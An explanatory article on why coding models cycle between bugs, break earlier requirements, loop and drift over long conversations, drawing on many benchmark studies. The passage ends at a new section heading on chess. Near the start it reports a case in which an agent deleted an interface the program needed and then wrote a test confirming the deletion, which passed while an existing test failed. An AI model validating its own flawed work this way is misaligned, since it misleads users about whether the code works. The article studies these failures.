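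*SciPredict* (2026) asked models to predict the results of scientific experiments. The models' confidence didn't track their accuracy, and neither did their ratings of how difficult or feasible a prediction was. Human ratings of difficulty and feasibility did track accuracy, both for the models' predictions and for people's own. A person's sense of difficulty can mislead them about a model, as Dreyfuss and Raux describe, but in some fields it is still a better guide than the model's own estimate.

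A model's internal activity may also contain information about its chances of success that its answers don't express. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) describes probes, which are simple classifiers, trained on models' internal activity before they began to answer. The probes could partly predict both whether a model would succeed and how difficult human test-takers had found the question. The signal for human difficulty was stable, but the signal for the model's own success was less stable and depended on how much reasoning the model did.

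When the researchers let GPT-OSS reason more on maths competition questions, the difficulty that the probe predicted for the model agreed less and less with the difficulty for students. Knowing which questions students find hard would have been a reasonable guide to where the model might fail at its lowest reasoning setting, but a worse guide at its highest.

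## Why does a coding model fix one bug and bring back another?

In November 2025, Sutskever described to Patel a cycle of returning bugs in vibe coding, where someone asks a model for a program and mostly doesn't read the code. When the user points out a bug, the model agrees and fixes it, but the fix can introduce a second bug. When the user points out the second, the model agrees again and can bring back the first, so "you can alternate between those".

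This is an anecdote, and Sutskever didn't name a model or say how often it happens. He tentatively suggested two explanations, both about training, but there may also be simpler causes in the repair itself.

### A bill split three ways

A very short program can get into this kind of cycle. Three friends want to split a restaurant bill of £10, or 1,000 pence, and ask a model for a function that tells each of them what to pay. The model divides the bill by the number of people and rounds down to a whole penny:

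```
from math import ceil, floor

def share(total, people):
    return floor(total / people)
```

Each friend pays 333 pence, which makes 999. The user complains that the restaurant is a penny short, so the model rounds up instead:

```
def share(total, people):
    return ceil(total / people)
```

Now each friend pays 334 pence, for a total of 1,002. The user complains that the group has paid 2 pence too much. The obvious fix is to round down again, which leaves the total a penny short, as before.

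Each patch deals with the latest complaint and ignores the one before. The restaurant must receive at least 1,000 pence and the friends must pay no more than 1,000, but 1,000 doesn't divide by three, so no single whole-penny amount can satisfy both requirements. A lasting repair has to drop an assumption that neither complaint mentioned, which is that everyone pays the same:

```
def shares(total, people):
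    base, left = divmod(total, people)
    return [base + 1] * left + [base] * (people - left)
```

Here `divmod` divides 1,000 by 3 and gives 333 with 1 left over, so one friend pays 334 pence and the other two pay 333 each. A current model should be able to handle a program this short. In a large program, though, the code for the two requirements may be in different files, and a model that fixes one file may never open the other.

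### How the earlier requirement gets lost

The model may be fixing the symptom rather than the cause. When a total is a penny short, the obvious fix is to round up, just as the obvious way to get to a car wash 50 metres away is to walk, even though the car has to get there too. Rounding up removes the symptom, but a lasting fix requires finding out why the total was wrong.

The model may also have no record of the earlier complaint. Some harnesses show a model only the current code, and a long conversation can exceed the amount of text a model can read at once. A missing record wouldn't explain Sutskever's example, where the first complaint is only a few messages back. There, the model would have to be reading the complaint but failing to apply it to the new repair. The conversation also contains the model's own faulty patches, which may make another mistake more likely.

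A test could still check the requirement after the model has lost track of it. For the bill, the test would check after every change that the shares add up to the total. Coding agents, which are models that edit and run code by themselves, often write tests, but these can contain the same mistake as the code. *RepoClean* (2026) tests agents on removing obsolete code from real projects. In one task, the model Kimi deleted an interface that the program still needed, then wrote a test to confirm that the interface was gone. That test passed, but one of the project's existing test files failed.

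The last candidate explanation is that the model agrees with the user before working out what is wrong. It may have little basis for disagreeing. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, asked ten recent models to judge whether finished code was correct, and the models were right only 53% of the time. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, while OpenAI's models rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code.

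But a model can agree with a false complaint without doing damage. Cuadron and Gupta also told GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra that randomly chosen pieces of their correct work had failed. About 98% of the needless repairs left the work passing its tests. Agreeing readily therefore seems unlikely, on its own, to cause many bug cycles in these two models, at least when nothing is wrong.

### How long a cycle lasts

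Suppose that a program has two requirements, and that each repair fixes the one the user complained about but breaks the other with probability q. The cycle ends at the first repair that breaks nothing. The chance that this takes exactly n repairs is

q^(n − 1) × (1 − q)

and the expected number of repairs is

1 / (1 − q)

| q | Expected repairs | Chance of still having a bug after five repairs |
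|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.001% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 59% |

As q rises, the number of repairs grows slowly at first and then very quickly, so a user may not notice the problem until q is high. The average q can also be misleading. If q is 0 for half of all bugs and 0.9 for the other half, the average q is 0.45, which suggests about 1.8 repairs per bug. But half the bugs take one repair and the other half take ten on average, so the actual average is 5.5. A user could go for days without trouble and then spend an afternoon on one bug.

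The formula assumes that the model always fixes the reported bug. If it succeeds with probability r, and failed attempts change nothing, the expected number of attempts is 1 / (r(1 − q)). When r is 0.5, this is twice the expected number of repairs in the table.

It also assumes that each repair is sampled independently. If the software always picks the most probable token and the model's input contains only the current code, the same program will always get the same repair, so once an earlier version of the program comes back, the cycle repeats forever.

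### Two studies that looked for alternation

Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, gave a model correct and incorrect solutions to 20 competitive programming problems and asked it to fix any bugs it found. They then gave the model its own edited program and asked again. They did not show it a record of its earlier edits or a description of what the program was for.

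Many runs ended in a cycle of endlessly adding and removing the same change. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had to calculate the length of part of an internet address. It changed `l - k + 1` to `l - k`, although its explanation supported adding 1. In the next round it changed the code back, although its explanation now supported leaving out the 1. Some cycles alternated between a correct program and an incorrect one.

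When Flash-Lite made one small edit at a time in runs that began with correct programs, it broke a working program in 29% of rounds and repaired a broken one in only 6%. Small edits also led to many more cycles than rewriting the whole file. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that rewriting the file lets the model keep the program's logic consistent, whereas one small edit may require another to compensate, but they didn't test this directly.

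They did find a pattern in the internal activity of a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, that tracked whether the model treated a program as buggy. When they weakened the pattern, the model stopped editing, so it left all the correct programs intact but repaired none of the others. When they strengthened it, the model wrote that a working "Hello, World!" program "is correct and contains a bug". A model's tendency to treat programs as buggy can apparently keep a cycle going even when no user complains.

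Both models are small and old, and neither was given a description of the task, so they could only guess what counted as a bug. A user who reports a real fault gives a model much more information.

*Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, 2026) studied a closer case, with an automatic checker called Checkov in place of the user. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large, also old models, wrote files in Terraform, a language for setting up cloud services. Checkov tested the files against security rules, and the model received the errors and tried again, up to five times. In 28.5% of 5,968 runs, the result of at least one security check changed and then changed back.

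The three checks that did this most often all concerned access permissions. Agyekum and Santos suggest that the models were switching between versions that satisfied different subsets of the rules, as in the restaurant bill example but on a larger scale. The feedback listed the current errors but never the checks that the previous version had passed.

The 28.5% figure for oscillation is hard to accept as it stands, however. A check that changes and changes back must go from passing to failing at some point, but the researchers found such a regression in only 13.8% of runs. That figure fell to 3.3% when they left out ambiguous cases, in which the same check passed for one part of a file and failed for another. The paper doesn't explain how more runs could have an oscillation than a regression.

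Of the 2,639 regressions that Agyekum and Santos counted, 36.6% later returned to passing, most at the next repair. Repairs that caused a regression also changed more code, 140 lines on average compared with 54. Small edits caused more cycles in the competitive programming solutions, but those had only about 40 lines, so a model could rewrite one without losing track of much. In the Terraform files, large changes often added or removed whole resources, and their security settings could disappear with them. Difficult faults may also need larger changes.

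### Repairs that stop helping

More studies measure how quickly repeated repairs stop helping. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, gave 18 models a set of short Python problems and up to five chances to debug each answer. They described the usefulness of attempt number t by the curve

E(t) = E₀ × e^(−λt)

where E₀ is the share of problems solved at the start and λ is the rate of decay. Usefulness halves every ln(2)/λ attempts. For Microsoft's phi4, with a λ of 0.77, that is about every 0.9 attempts. Most models lost 60% to 80% of their debugging effectiveness within two or three attempts.

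Part of this decay would occur even if models debugged equally well on every attempt, because the easy bugs disappear first and later attempts face harder ones. The curve would also look the same whether a model alternated between two bugs or kept making the same mistake.

*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) describes a run in which Llama 4 Scout produced a type error, then a failed test, then another type error, and then a correct program. The second type error may not have been the same bug as the first. On another problem, Llama 3.1 8B failed the tests on all five attempts.

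*Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) found that models made most of their successful repairs in the first two of five passes. After that, they returned to the same places in the code and made similar changes without progress. This is an error loop in the broad sense, though the models weren't necessarily alternating between bugs. Letting them reason longer generally didn't help, partly because most models used up their token budget before writing any code.

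### Regressions in longer projects

Each repair in Sutskever's cycle causes a regression, meaning that it breaks something that worked before. Several recent benchmarks count regressions over long stretches of development, where an agent must keep meeting many earlier requirements.

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 100 tasks from the histories of real Python projects, with each task covering 233 days of development on average. In each of up to 20 rounds, one agent read the failing tests and listed up to five urgent requirements, and a second agent changed the code. Most models avoided any regression in fewer than a quarter of the tasks, and only two Claude Opus models did so in more than half. The second agent couldn't run tests, and its instructions were based on the tests then failing. This made it easy to break an earlier requirement, and it is harsher than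 ordinary practice, in which agents can usually run the code.

Newer versions don't always cause fewer regressions. *TensorBench* (2026), which tests agents on numerical computing software, found that Claude 4.7 broke existing tests in 16.1% of its patches, down from 27.1% for Claude 4.6. But the rate for OpenAI's Codex rose from 28.1% in version 5.3 to 36.7% in 5.4, then fell to 23.6% in 5.5. Codex solved a larger share of tasks with each new version, even in 5.4, when regressions increased.

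Many coding tests start every task from code written by human developers. According to *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026), this overstates how well agents do when they have to build on their own work. Cuadron and Gupta's benchmark avoids this problem and provides the best evidence about late-2026 agents. They turned the histories of 140 Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests. The agent handled each request in a new conversation, starting from the code it had left after the previous request. Hidden tests checked the result, but the agent never learned whether it had passed.

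The ten agents completed 66% to 84% of the individual requests, but on average they finished only 51% of the chains with every test passing. A test that had passed earlier in the chain later failed in 23% of attempts by Claude Opus 5.5, 35% by GPT-6 Astra and 43% by Kimi K3. The broken test usually came from an earlier request in the same chain.

This happened more because agents don't notice their mistakes than because they write poor code. When all the earlier code had passed its tests, agents did almost as well on their own code as on the developers', with a gap of less than 4 percentage points for every model. A request that followed an undetected mistake failed about twice as often as one on clean code. Part of that difference was due to harder requests after a mistake. Cuadron and Gupta accounted for this by trying three models on the same requests with the developers' code, and most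 of the difference remained for two of them.

On their own, the agents eventually fixed only 14% to 33% of the failing tests. Most mistakes stayed in the code, which left little opportunity for the back-and-forth Sutskever described, because that requires someone to report each bug.

In a second experiment, Cuadron and Gupta told the agent after each failed request that verification had failed, without saying what was wrong, and let it try one repair. Average completion rose from 51% to 59%. But the share of chains with a regression also rose, by 3 to 9 percentage points depending on the model, so the repairs appear to have broken things that worked.

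There seems to be no published measurement of how often late-2026 agents alternate between two bugs. The 23% to 43% figures don't estimate this, because one regression in 20 requests isn't a cycle, and most of those regressions happened while the agent was adding something new rather than responding to a complaint. They do show that the strongest agents still commonly make changes that break earlier requirements, which is the main part of the cycle.

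### What breaks the cycle

A regression test keeps checking an old requirement even when no one is thinking about it. In the bill example, a test that the shares add up to exactly 1,000 pence would fail whether the code rounded up or down, which would suggest that equal shares can't work.

A test only helps an agent avoid breaking working code if the agent knows to run it. In *TDAD*, Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026) gave a small Qwen model 100 real software issues and counted how many previously passing tests its patches broke. The model broke 6.08% of those tests with ordinary instructions and 9.94% when told to write tests first. When they also gave it a map of which tests were relevant to which files, it broke 1.82%.

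Nearly all of this improvement, 390 of the 407 tests saved, comes from two issues. On one, the model broke all 322 tests with ordinary instructions and only 12 with the map. On the other, it broke all 80 with ordinary instructions and none with the map, because it submitted no patch. With the map, about a third of patches still broke at least one test, slightly more than without it. The map may therefore prevent the worst failures, but there is little evidence that it makes regressions less frequent.

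Running the code gives the model more specific feedback than a complaint does. Cuadron and Gupta repeatedly told GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 that verification had failed. The models had repaired about 30% of their mistakes after one message and 54% to 59% after eight, with little gain after the fourth. Naming the failing tests once worked about as well as sending the bare message three times. In the bill example, "the shares come to 1,002 pence and should come to 1,000" is a better report than "it's still wrong". Once a mistake was repaired, the next request was no more likely to fail than if the mistake had never happened.

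The check has to be independent of the agent's own understanding, though. The agents in these experiments could already run code and write tests, but passing their own tests barely lowered the chance that they had made a mistake.

A version history would let the model see that it had already tried rounding down. Wang-Lin and colleagues detected cycles by checking whether a program matched an earlier one from the same run. A harness could run the same check and stop or warn the model when it finds a match. This would miss an old bug that returned in new code, but a regression test could catch it. Agyekum and Santos propose warning the model whenever a check that used to pass starts to fail. They didn't test the idea, and none of these studies measures how well version history works by itself.

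Users often start a new conversation when a model seems stuck, but the evidence on whether this helps depends on what they discard. Adnan and Kuhn discarded both the conversation and the faulty code, and gave the model only the original problem. With the total number of attempts kept at six, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's success rate from 72.6% to 82.3%. They tested restarts at two different points, and all nine models improved with at least one of them, although two did slightly worse with the earlier restart.

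When Cuadron and Gupta cleared the conversation but kept the broken code, the next request was about as likely to fail as before for GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, and about 4 percentage points more likely to fail for Claude Fable 5. The models and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the results suggest that a stuck user should go back to a version from before the problems began. The new request should state both requirements, because a model given only the complaint about the missing penny may well round up again.

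## Does one mistake make the next more likely?

In Adnan and Kuhn's tests, restarting helped models when it discarded both the faulty code and the conversation. This suggests that a model's earlier mistakes can cause later ones, but many long tasks would fail even if each mistake were independent of the others.

If a model gets each step right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it completes t steps without a mistake with probability p^t. At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99^100, or 36.6%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the number of steps H at which the chance of success falls to s:

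H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Chance of 100 steps without a mistake | Steps at which the chance falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 36.6% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90.5% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.0% | 6,931 |

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to a single-step score, but it lets a model complete tasks ten times as long.

If one mistake makes others more likely, more mistakes follow the first, but the chance of a flawless run stays the same because the effect only begins after a mistake. Suppose a model errs on 1% of steps until its first mistake and on 10% afterwards. It will complete 100 steps without a mistake 36.6% of the time, the same as if its error rate had stayed at 1%, but it will average 4.3 mistakes per run instead of one. The extra mistakes matter most in work where a model could otherwise recover from a mistake.

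### Why a mistake could lead to others

Pre-training teaches a model to predict how a text continues. If the first three sums on a worksheet are wrong, the next is more likely to be wrong than if all three were right, so a good predictor should assign a higher probability to another wrong answer. When a model writes, each token it produces becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next one. Its own mistakes can therefore make further mistakes more likely, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They suggest that this is related to a model's useful ability to pick up a format from a few examples, which also relies on the preceding text.

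A difficult task or a confusing prompt can cause several mistakes in one run, so a run with many mistakes doesn't prove that earlier ones made later ones more likely. To test whether they did, an experimenter has to change the earlier answers and keep the task the same.

### Wrong answers planted in the history

Sinha and colleagues used a very simple task. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model was given one word and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models they tested were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet when the models had to answer without writing any reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A model that was 99% accurate on every turn would have had an 86% chance.

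The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of wrong totals, and measured accuracy on turn 100. They checked only whether the model had added the new number correctly to its previous total, so an earlier wrong total didn't count as a new mistake.

The smaller models still did worse on turn 100 than on turn 1 when the history was fully correct, so the length of the conversation itself lowers accuracy. Three much larger models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were almost perfect on turn 100 with a correct history, but their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Making the models larger had largely removed the effect of length but not self-conditioning.

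Test-time reasoning did solve the problem in this task. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were about as accurate on turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to aim for a correct result more than a likely continuation, and the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models reason afresh each time. Their written reasoning didn't refer back to their old totals. They could ignore those totals because all the words were still in the conversation. An agent that has already changed twenty files can't ignore its earlier work so easily.

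Other remedies helped less. Asking models to recheck their previous total helped some Gemma models at first, but the extra text soon filled the space they had for input. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly benefited, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check. Taking a majority vote over several answers on each turn helped Gemma 3 12B only slightly. Showing it only the most recent turns helped much more, though this works only when the model doesn't need information from earlier turns.

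The researchers also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't get beyond six without reasoning, while with reasoning GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. If GPT-5's mistakes were independent, it made one only about every 10,000 steps. Even these models, which are now old, could be extremely reliable at a simple step when they reasoned.

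### When the model has to read a wrong answer

Reasoning gives less protection when the task requires the model to examine the earlier mistake. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 reasoning models on difficult problems, with and without an incorrect draft solution in the prompt. They told the models to check the draft before writing a new solution. The table shows results for some of the models, averaged over four sets of competition maths problems.

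| | No draft | One incorrect draft |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 83.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.7% | 46.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7% | 17.5% |

The four sets contain only 60 problems in total, so the small drops for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 could be due to chance. The drops for the other three models are too large to be explained that way.

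Most models still did much worse when the prompt stated that the draft was wrong, so failing to spot the mistake isn't the only problem. Cheng and colleagues examined what models carry over from a draft using the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24, because a program can compare the structures of different solutions. The models' new attempts resembled the incorrect draft more closely than attempts made without a draft did, which suggests that they were reusing parts of its approach.

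Many of these drafts came from other models, so this isn't strictly self-conditioning. In a separate test, Cheng and colleagues repeatedly gave GPT-OSS-20B its own previous solution to improve. Its accuracy gradually fell, while a majority vote over independent attempts became more accurate with more attempts. With a model like this, a user would do better to ask again from scratch than to ask it to improve a failed attempt.

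A model that usually solves a problem may still fail at it after an earlier error in the conversation. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compared how often models solved each of a set of spatial problems with and without such an error. For GPT-4.1, the success rate without the error barely predicted the rate with it (the correlation was 0.13, which could be chance). The correlation was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the problems these two models solved more often without the error tended to be the ones they solved more often with it.

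### Repeating the same words

People use "loop" for several patterns. A model may repeat the same sentence, keep trying a plan that has failed, or build a whole conversation on an early wrong assumption. A fix for one may not help with another.

Literal repetition is the easiest error loop to identify because a program can search for it. *AgentVQA* (2026) gives an example in which GLM-4.1V-Thinking, while describing a video, kept writing that the person placed another triangle next to the circle.

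In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave open reasoning models competition maths problems and had the software always pick the most probable token. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same stretch of text, about the length of a long sentence, at least 20 times. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its responses, and one with 32 billion in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B, which its developers had trained to imitate the larger QwQ-32B, looped in 30% of responses, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B itself. The smaller model must have learned something wrongly, since a perfect imitation would loop no more often.

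One way this can happen takes only a little arithmetic. Suppose that at some point in a problem, the training examples go back to the start with probability p and otherwise take the correct next step. A model that can't tell the correct step from n equally plausible ones, including the correct one, will divide the remaining probability among them:

probability of each forward step = (1 − p) / n

If the training examples go back 30% of the time (p = 0.3) and split the rest evenly among five forward steps (n = 5), each forward step has a probability of 14%. Software that always picks the most probable option will then go back every time, although the examples went forward more than twice as often as back. When Pipis and colleagues trained a small network on an artificial path-finding task with these numbers, it often went back and forth between the first two points. It reached the goal 5.5%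 of the time, compared with 20% for choosing one of the five paths at random.

A second version of the task shows that repeated mistakes don't always cause one another. The network had to pick one of five paths and return to the start if it was wrong, and it kept picking the same wrong paths. Some of this repetition came from a lasting bias that affected the same decision each time. The option the network ranked second also stayed the same in 60% of pairs of consecutive visits, and the network can't have been copying that from its earlier choices, because it hadn't taken that option. Self-conditioning may also have contributed to the repeated mistakes, since the network had access to its earlier choices.

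Once a real model starts to repeat itself, though, it assigns a higher probability to each further repetition, so the loop becomes steadily harder to escape.

Adding randomness to the choice of tokens breaks many of these loops, and developers often recommend it, but it doesn't correct what the model has learned. On a version of the path-finding task that included some exploration, the network with added randomness still took 67.4 steps on average, while a perfect learner would have taken 24.6.

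Stronger models seem to loop much less. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, wrote 700 problems of kinds that tend to cause loops, such as long division and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. A DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters looped on 62% of them, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro looped on only about 5% when reasoning, mostly by repeating digits. Neither looped on a set of ordinary competition problems. In an open model the researchers examined more closely, the sentences repeated the same ideas in different words before they became identical. A monitor that detected the repeated ideas could stop the model before it wasted much computation.

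### Persisting with a failed plan

An agent can also repeat an action while describing it differently each time, so a search for repeated text may miss the loop. *DeLoop* (2026) instead looks for a repeated tool call that returns the same result. Some repetition is useful, such as checking whether a long program has finished. *TIDE* (2026) therefore allows an agent to return to an earlier state and counts a loop only if the agent then repeats the same cycle.

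Choosing the right tool once doesn't prevent a model from repeating actions. In *Stop Going in Circles* (2026), a model called Jev-1.13.0 picked the correct tool in all 200 isolated cases. The study then tested it on three sets of interactive tasks and counted a step as repeated if the model had already taken the same action in the same state at least twice.

| | Tasks with repeated steps | Of these, failed |
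|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 44 of 134 | 30 |
| MapReader | 64 of 100 | 61 |
| Cooking | 51 of 100 | 44 |

Repeated steps made up 48% to 88% of the steps in the failed tasks. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), where a model tried to open a mechanical puzzle, success rates fell as loops became more common (correlation of −0.69). *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) also found that repeated actions were strongly correlated with failure in two coding agents.

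But in some loops, a difficult task could cause both the repetition and the failure. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites a similar problem in a study of 9,374 runs by coding agents. Longer runs failed more often, but the relationship reversed once the researchers accounted for difficulty. Sinha and colleagues read notes on failed runs from three agent benchmarks and estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, but they acknowledge that such judgements are subjective.

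Starting an agent in the middle of a loop is more informative. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) does this by giving models the record of a run in which an agent has already repeated a useless action, in some cases six times. Some models wrote that clicking a link had done nothing and tried something else, while others clicked it again without acknowledging the failed attempts. Those attempts were in the models' input, so forgetting can't explain why some models repeated the action.

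A harness can detect the simplest loops without relying on the model. OpenHands, a widely used harness for coding agents, flags an agent as stuck when the same action returns the same result four times in a row. Developers can also train the model to escape loops. *DeLoop* finds places where an agent repeated itself and later recovered, and trains the model to prefer the later action. This reduced the loop rate of Qwen3-8B on a set of coding tasks from 57.3% to 6.1%, compared with 15.0% for reinforcement learning that penalised repeated actions.

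### Drifting from an early assumption

Some conversations go wrong without any visible repetition. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces that a simulated user revealed one at a time. In one maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, so it takes 5 hours to have 60. A model that hasn't yet been told about the melting might assume there isn't any and answer 3 hours, then keep part of that solution after it is told.

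The researchers ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models. Scores were on average 39% lower than when the models received the whole instruction at once, even though models could make several attempts and the conversation ended as soon as one was correct. The wording of the pieces explained little of the drop, since models kept 95% of their original performance when they got all the pieces in a single message. Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others.

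The models mainly became less consistent. Their scores in their best conversations fell by 16%, while the gap between their best and worst conversations more than doubled. They could often still solve the problem, but their success varied much more from one conversation to the next.

Repeating the whole instruction at the end helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1% in the ordinary conversations and 76.6% after a final reminder that listed every piece of the instruction. It scored 90.9% when it got the same list with no conversation before it. The earlier conversation therefore lowered its score by about 14 points, even though the reminder contained all the information it needed. Laban and colleagues attribute this to models answering too early and then relying too heavily on those answers. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the wrong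 answers from that of the rest of the conversation.

Newer models also lose accuracy over several turns. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), which tested models including GPT-5.1, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, found relative drops of up to about 30% when users changed their request partway through. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 for the first answer to 59.0 for the next. Follow-up questions may simply be harder, so this is weaker evidence than a drop measured on the same problem. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports that letting a model look up documents doesn't prevent the decline.

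Removing the model's old replies can help in real conversations. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and three open models on logs of real chats, with GPT-5 as the judge. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often gave answers as good as those based on the full history, and sometimes better. Deleting the whole history made answers much worse, although 36.4% of users' later messages could be understood without it.

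In one of their examples, a user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for drawing complex data as a map, and later asked for another method, t-SNE, instead. With the old code still in the conversation, the model carried over a setting that was wrong for t-SNE. When the researchers removed the old reply, the model wrote correct code. A summary of a conversation should keep the user's requirements, but it can often leave out the model's first attempt to meet them.

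### Is the harness to blame?

Loops could come from the software around a model, called a harness, rather than the model itself. Long tasks produce more text than a model can read at once, so many harnesses compress the earlier part. If the compressed version omits that an action failed, the model can reasonably try it again. *DeLoop* cites Min and colleagues (2026), who found that repeated compression makes agents explore the same places again and that better compression instructions reduce this. The task environment can contribute too. In the mechanical puzzle, a failed move changed nothing, so the model kept receiving nearly the same input.

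But the harness can't explain all of it. Pipis and colleagues found loops within single responses, where no harness could have dropped information. Sinha and colleagues' models became less accurate when more of the earlier answers were wrong and nothing else changed. Agents in *DeLoop* still looped when their summaries were designed to keep past actions. Its training also cut Qwen3-8B's loop rate by about nine-tenths without changing how the harness compressed the history, so missing information is unlikely to be the whole problem.

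## How does training make some skills strong and leave others weak?

The extra training in *DeLoop* removed about nine-tenths of a small model's loops, so some weaknesses may persist only because nobody has trained the model out of them. Developers build a skill mainly by adding text that demonstrates it to the pre-training data, or by rewarding the model for using it successfully in reinforcement learning. These two methods favour different skills.

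### What the training text contains

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, so a shift of 1 turns "cat" into "dbu". A person who can decode shifts of 1 and 3 can also decode a shift of 2. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2.

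The explanation seems to be that people rarely write about a shift of 2. A shift of 1 is the obvious example, Julius Caesar used 3, and online forums use 13 to hide spoilers. These were the three most common shifts in C4, a large public collection of web text. GPT-4 scored at least 50% on each and under 3% on all the others. Frequency doesn't explain everything, though, because GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, which was by far the most common. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have differed from C4.

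GPT-4 showed the same pattern in other tasks. It could multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, 33% of the time, but it never succeeded at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31. It sorted words correctly 80% of the time in alphabetical order and 32% of the time in reverse, and alphabetical order is mentioned about 150 times as often in C4. Ascending and descending order for numbers are mentioned about equally often, and GPT-4 scored 82% and 80% on them, so sorting backwards isn't difficult in itself.

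The frequency of the answer matters as well. When GPT-4 had to reverse a list of words, it succeeded 97% of the time if the result was an ordinary sentence but only 53% if it was an improbable string. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | question) ∝ P(question | answer) × P(answer)

The first term on the right measures how well an answer fits the question, and the second measures how common the answer is in general. The second term would make no difference if the model's first term ruled out every answer but one, but when several answers remain possible, it gives common ones an advantage.

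Suppose a model is counting letters, and its reading of the string favours the right number over the neighbouring one by 3 to 1. Suppose also that 30 appears in text five times as often as 29. If the right answer is 30, the odds in its favour are 3 × 5, or 15 to 1, a probability of 94%. If the right answer is 29, the odds are 3 to 5, a probability of 38%. A model that always picks the most probable answer will therefore write 30 even when the answer is 29, as GPT-4 did in one of the paper's examples. A more reliable reading would prevent this mistake. If the reading favoured 29 by 100 to 1, the probability of 29 would be 95%.

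The effect of frequency should therefore shrink as models improve, and last longest on hard questions. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found roughly this when they tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. GPT-4 had correctly formed acronyms from the first letters of words 76% of the time and from the second letters 3%, but o1-preview scored 100% and 99.9%. It still used far more reasoning tokens for the second letters. The gap in accuracy also returned when the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that began with "i". o1-preview's accuracy at decoding ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable.

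That model is now two years old, but *FreqBLiMP* (September 2026) found a similar effect in grammar by replacing common words with very rare ones in sentences that test the same rule. On one passive construction, six models' average accuracy at judging sentences fell from 91.4% to 76.2%, one of the largest drops. According to the paper, such drops may not be purely a loss of grammatical knowledge, because people may also be less sure which constructions a rare word allows.

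Common tasks may differ from rare ones in other ways, so a correlation with frequency doesn't prove that frequency is the cause. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) provides better evidence by inserting unusual tasks into pre-training data at chosen frequencies and training models of several sizes. One task was modular addition, in which totals wrap around as hours do on a clock. When the tasks were rare, only the larger models learned them. A model's size therefore affects how many examples it needs, which may be one reason larger models have fewer gaps.

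Adding data can also strengthen a group of skills. In *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025), a model whose pre-training included a large and varied set of reasoning examples scored 28.4% higher in maths and 9% higher in code than one without them. A smaller set of higher-quality examples helped much less.

Outsiders can rarely check these explanations on leading models, because developers keep their training text private. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) identified only two model families, OLMo and Pythia, with fully open and searchable pre-training data.

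### Did GPT-4 get better at chess because of chess data?

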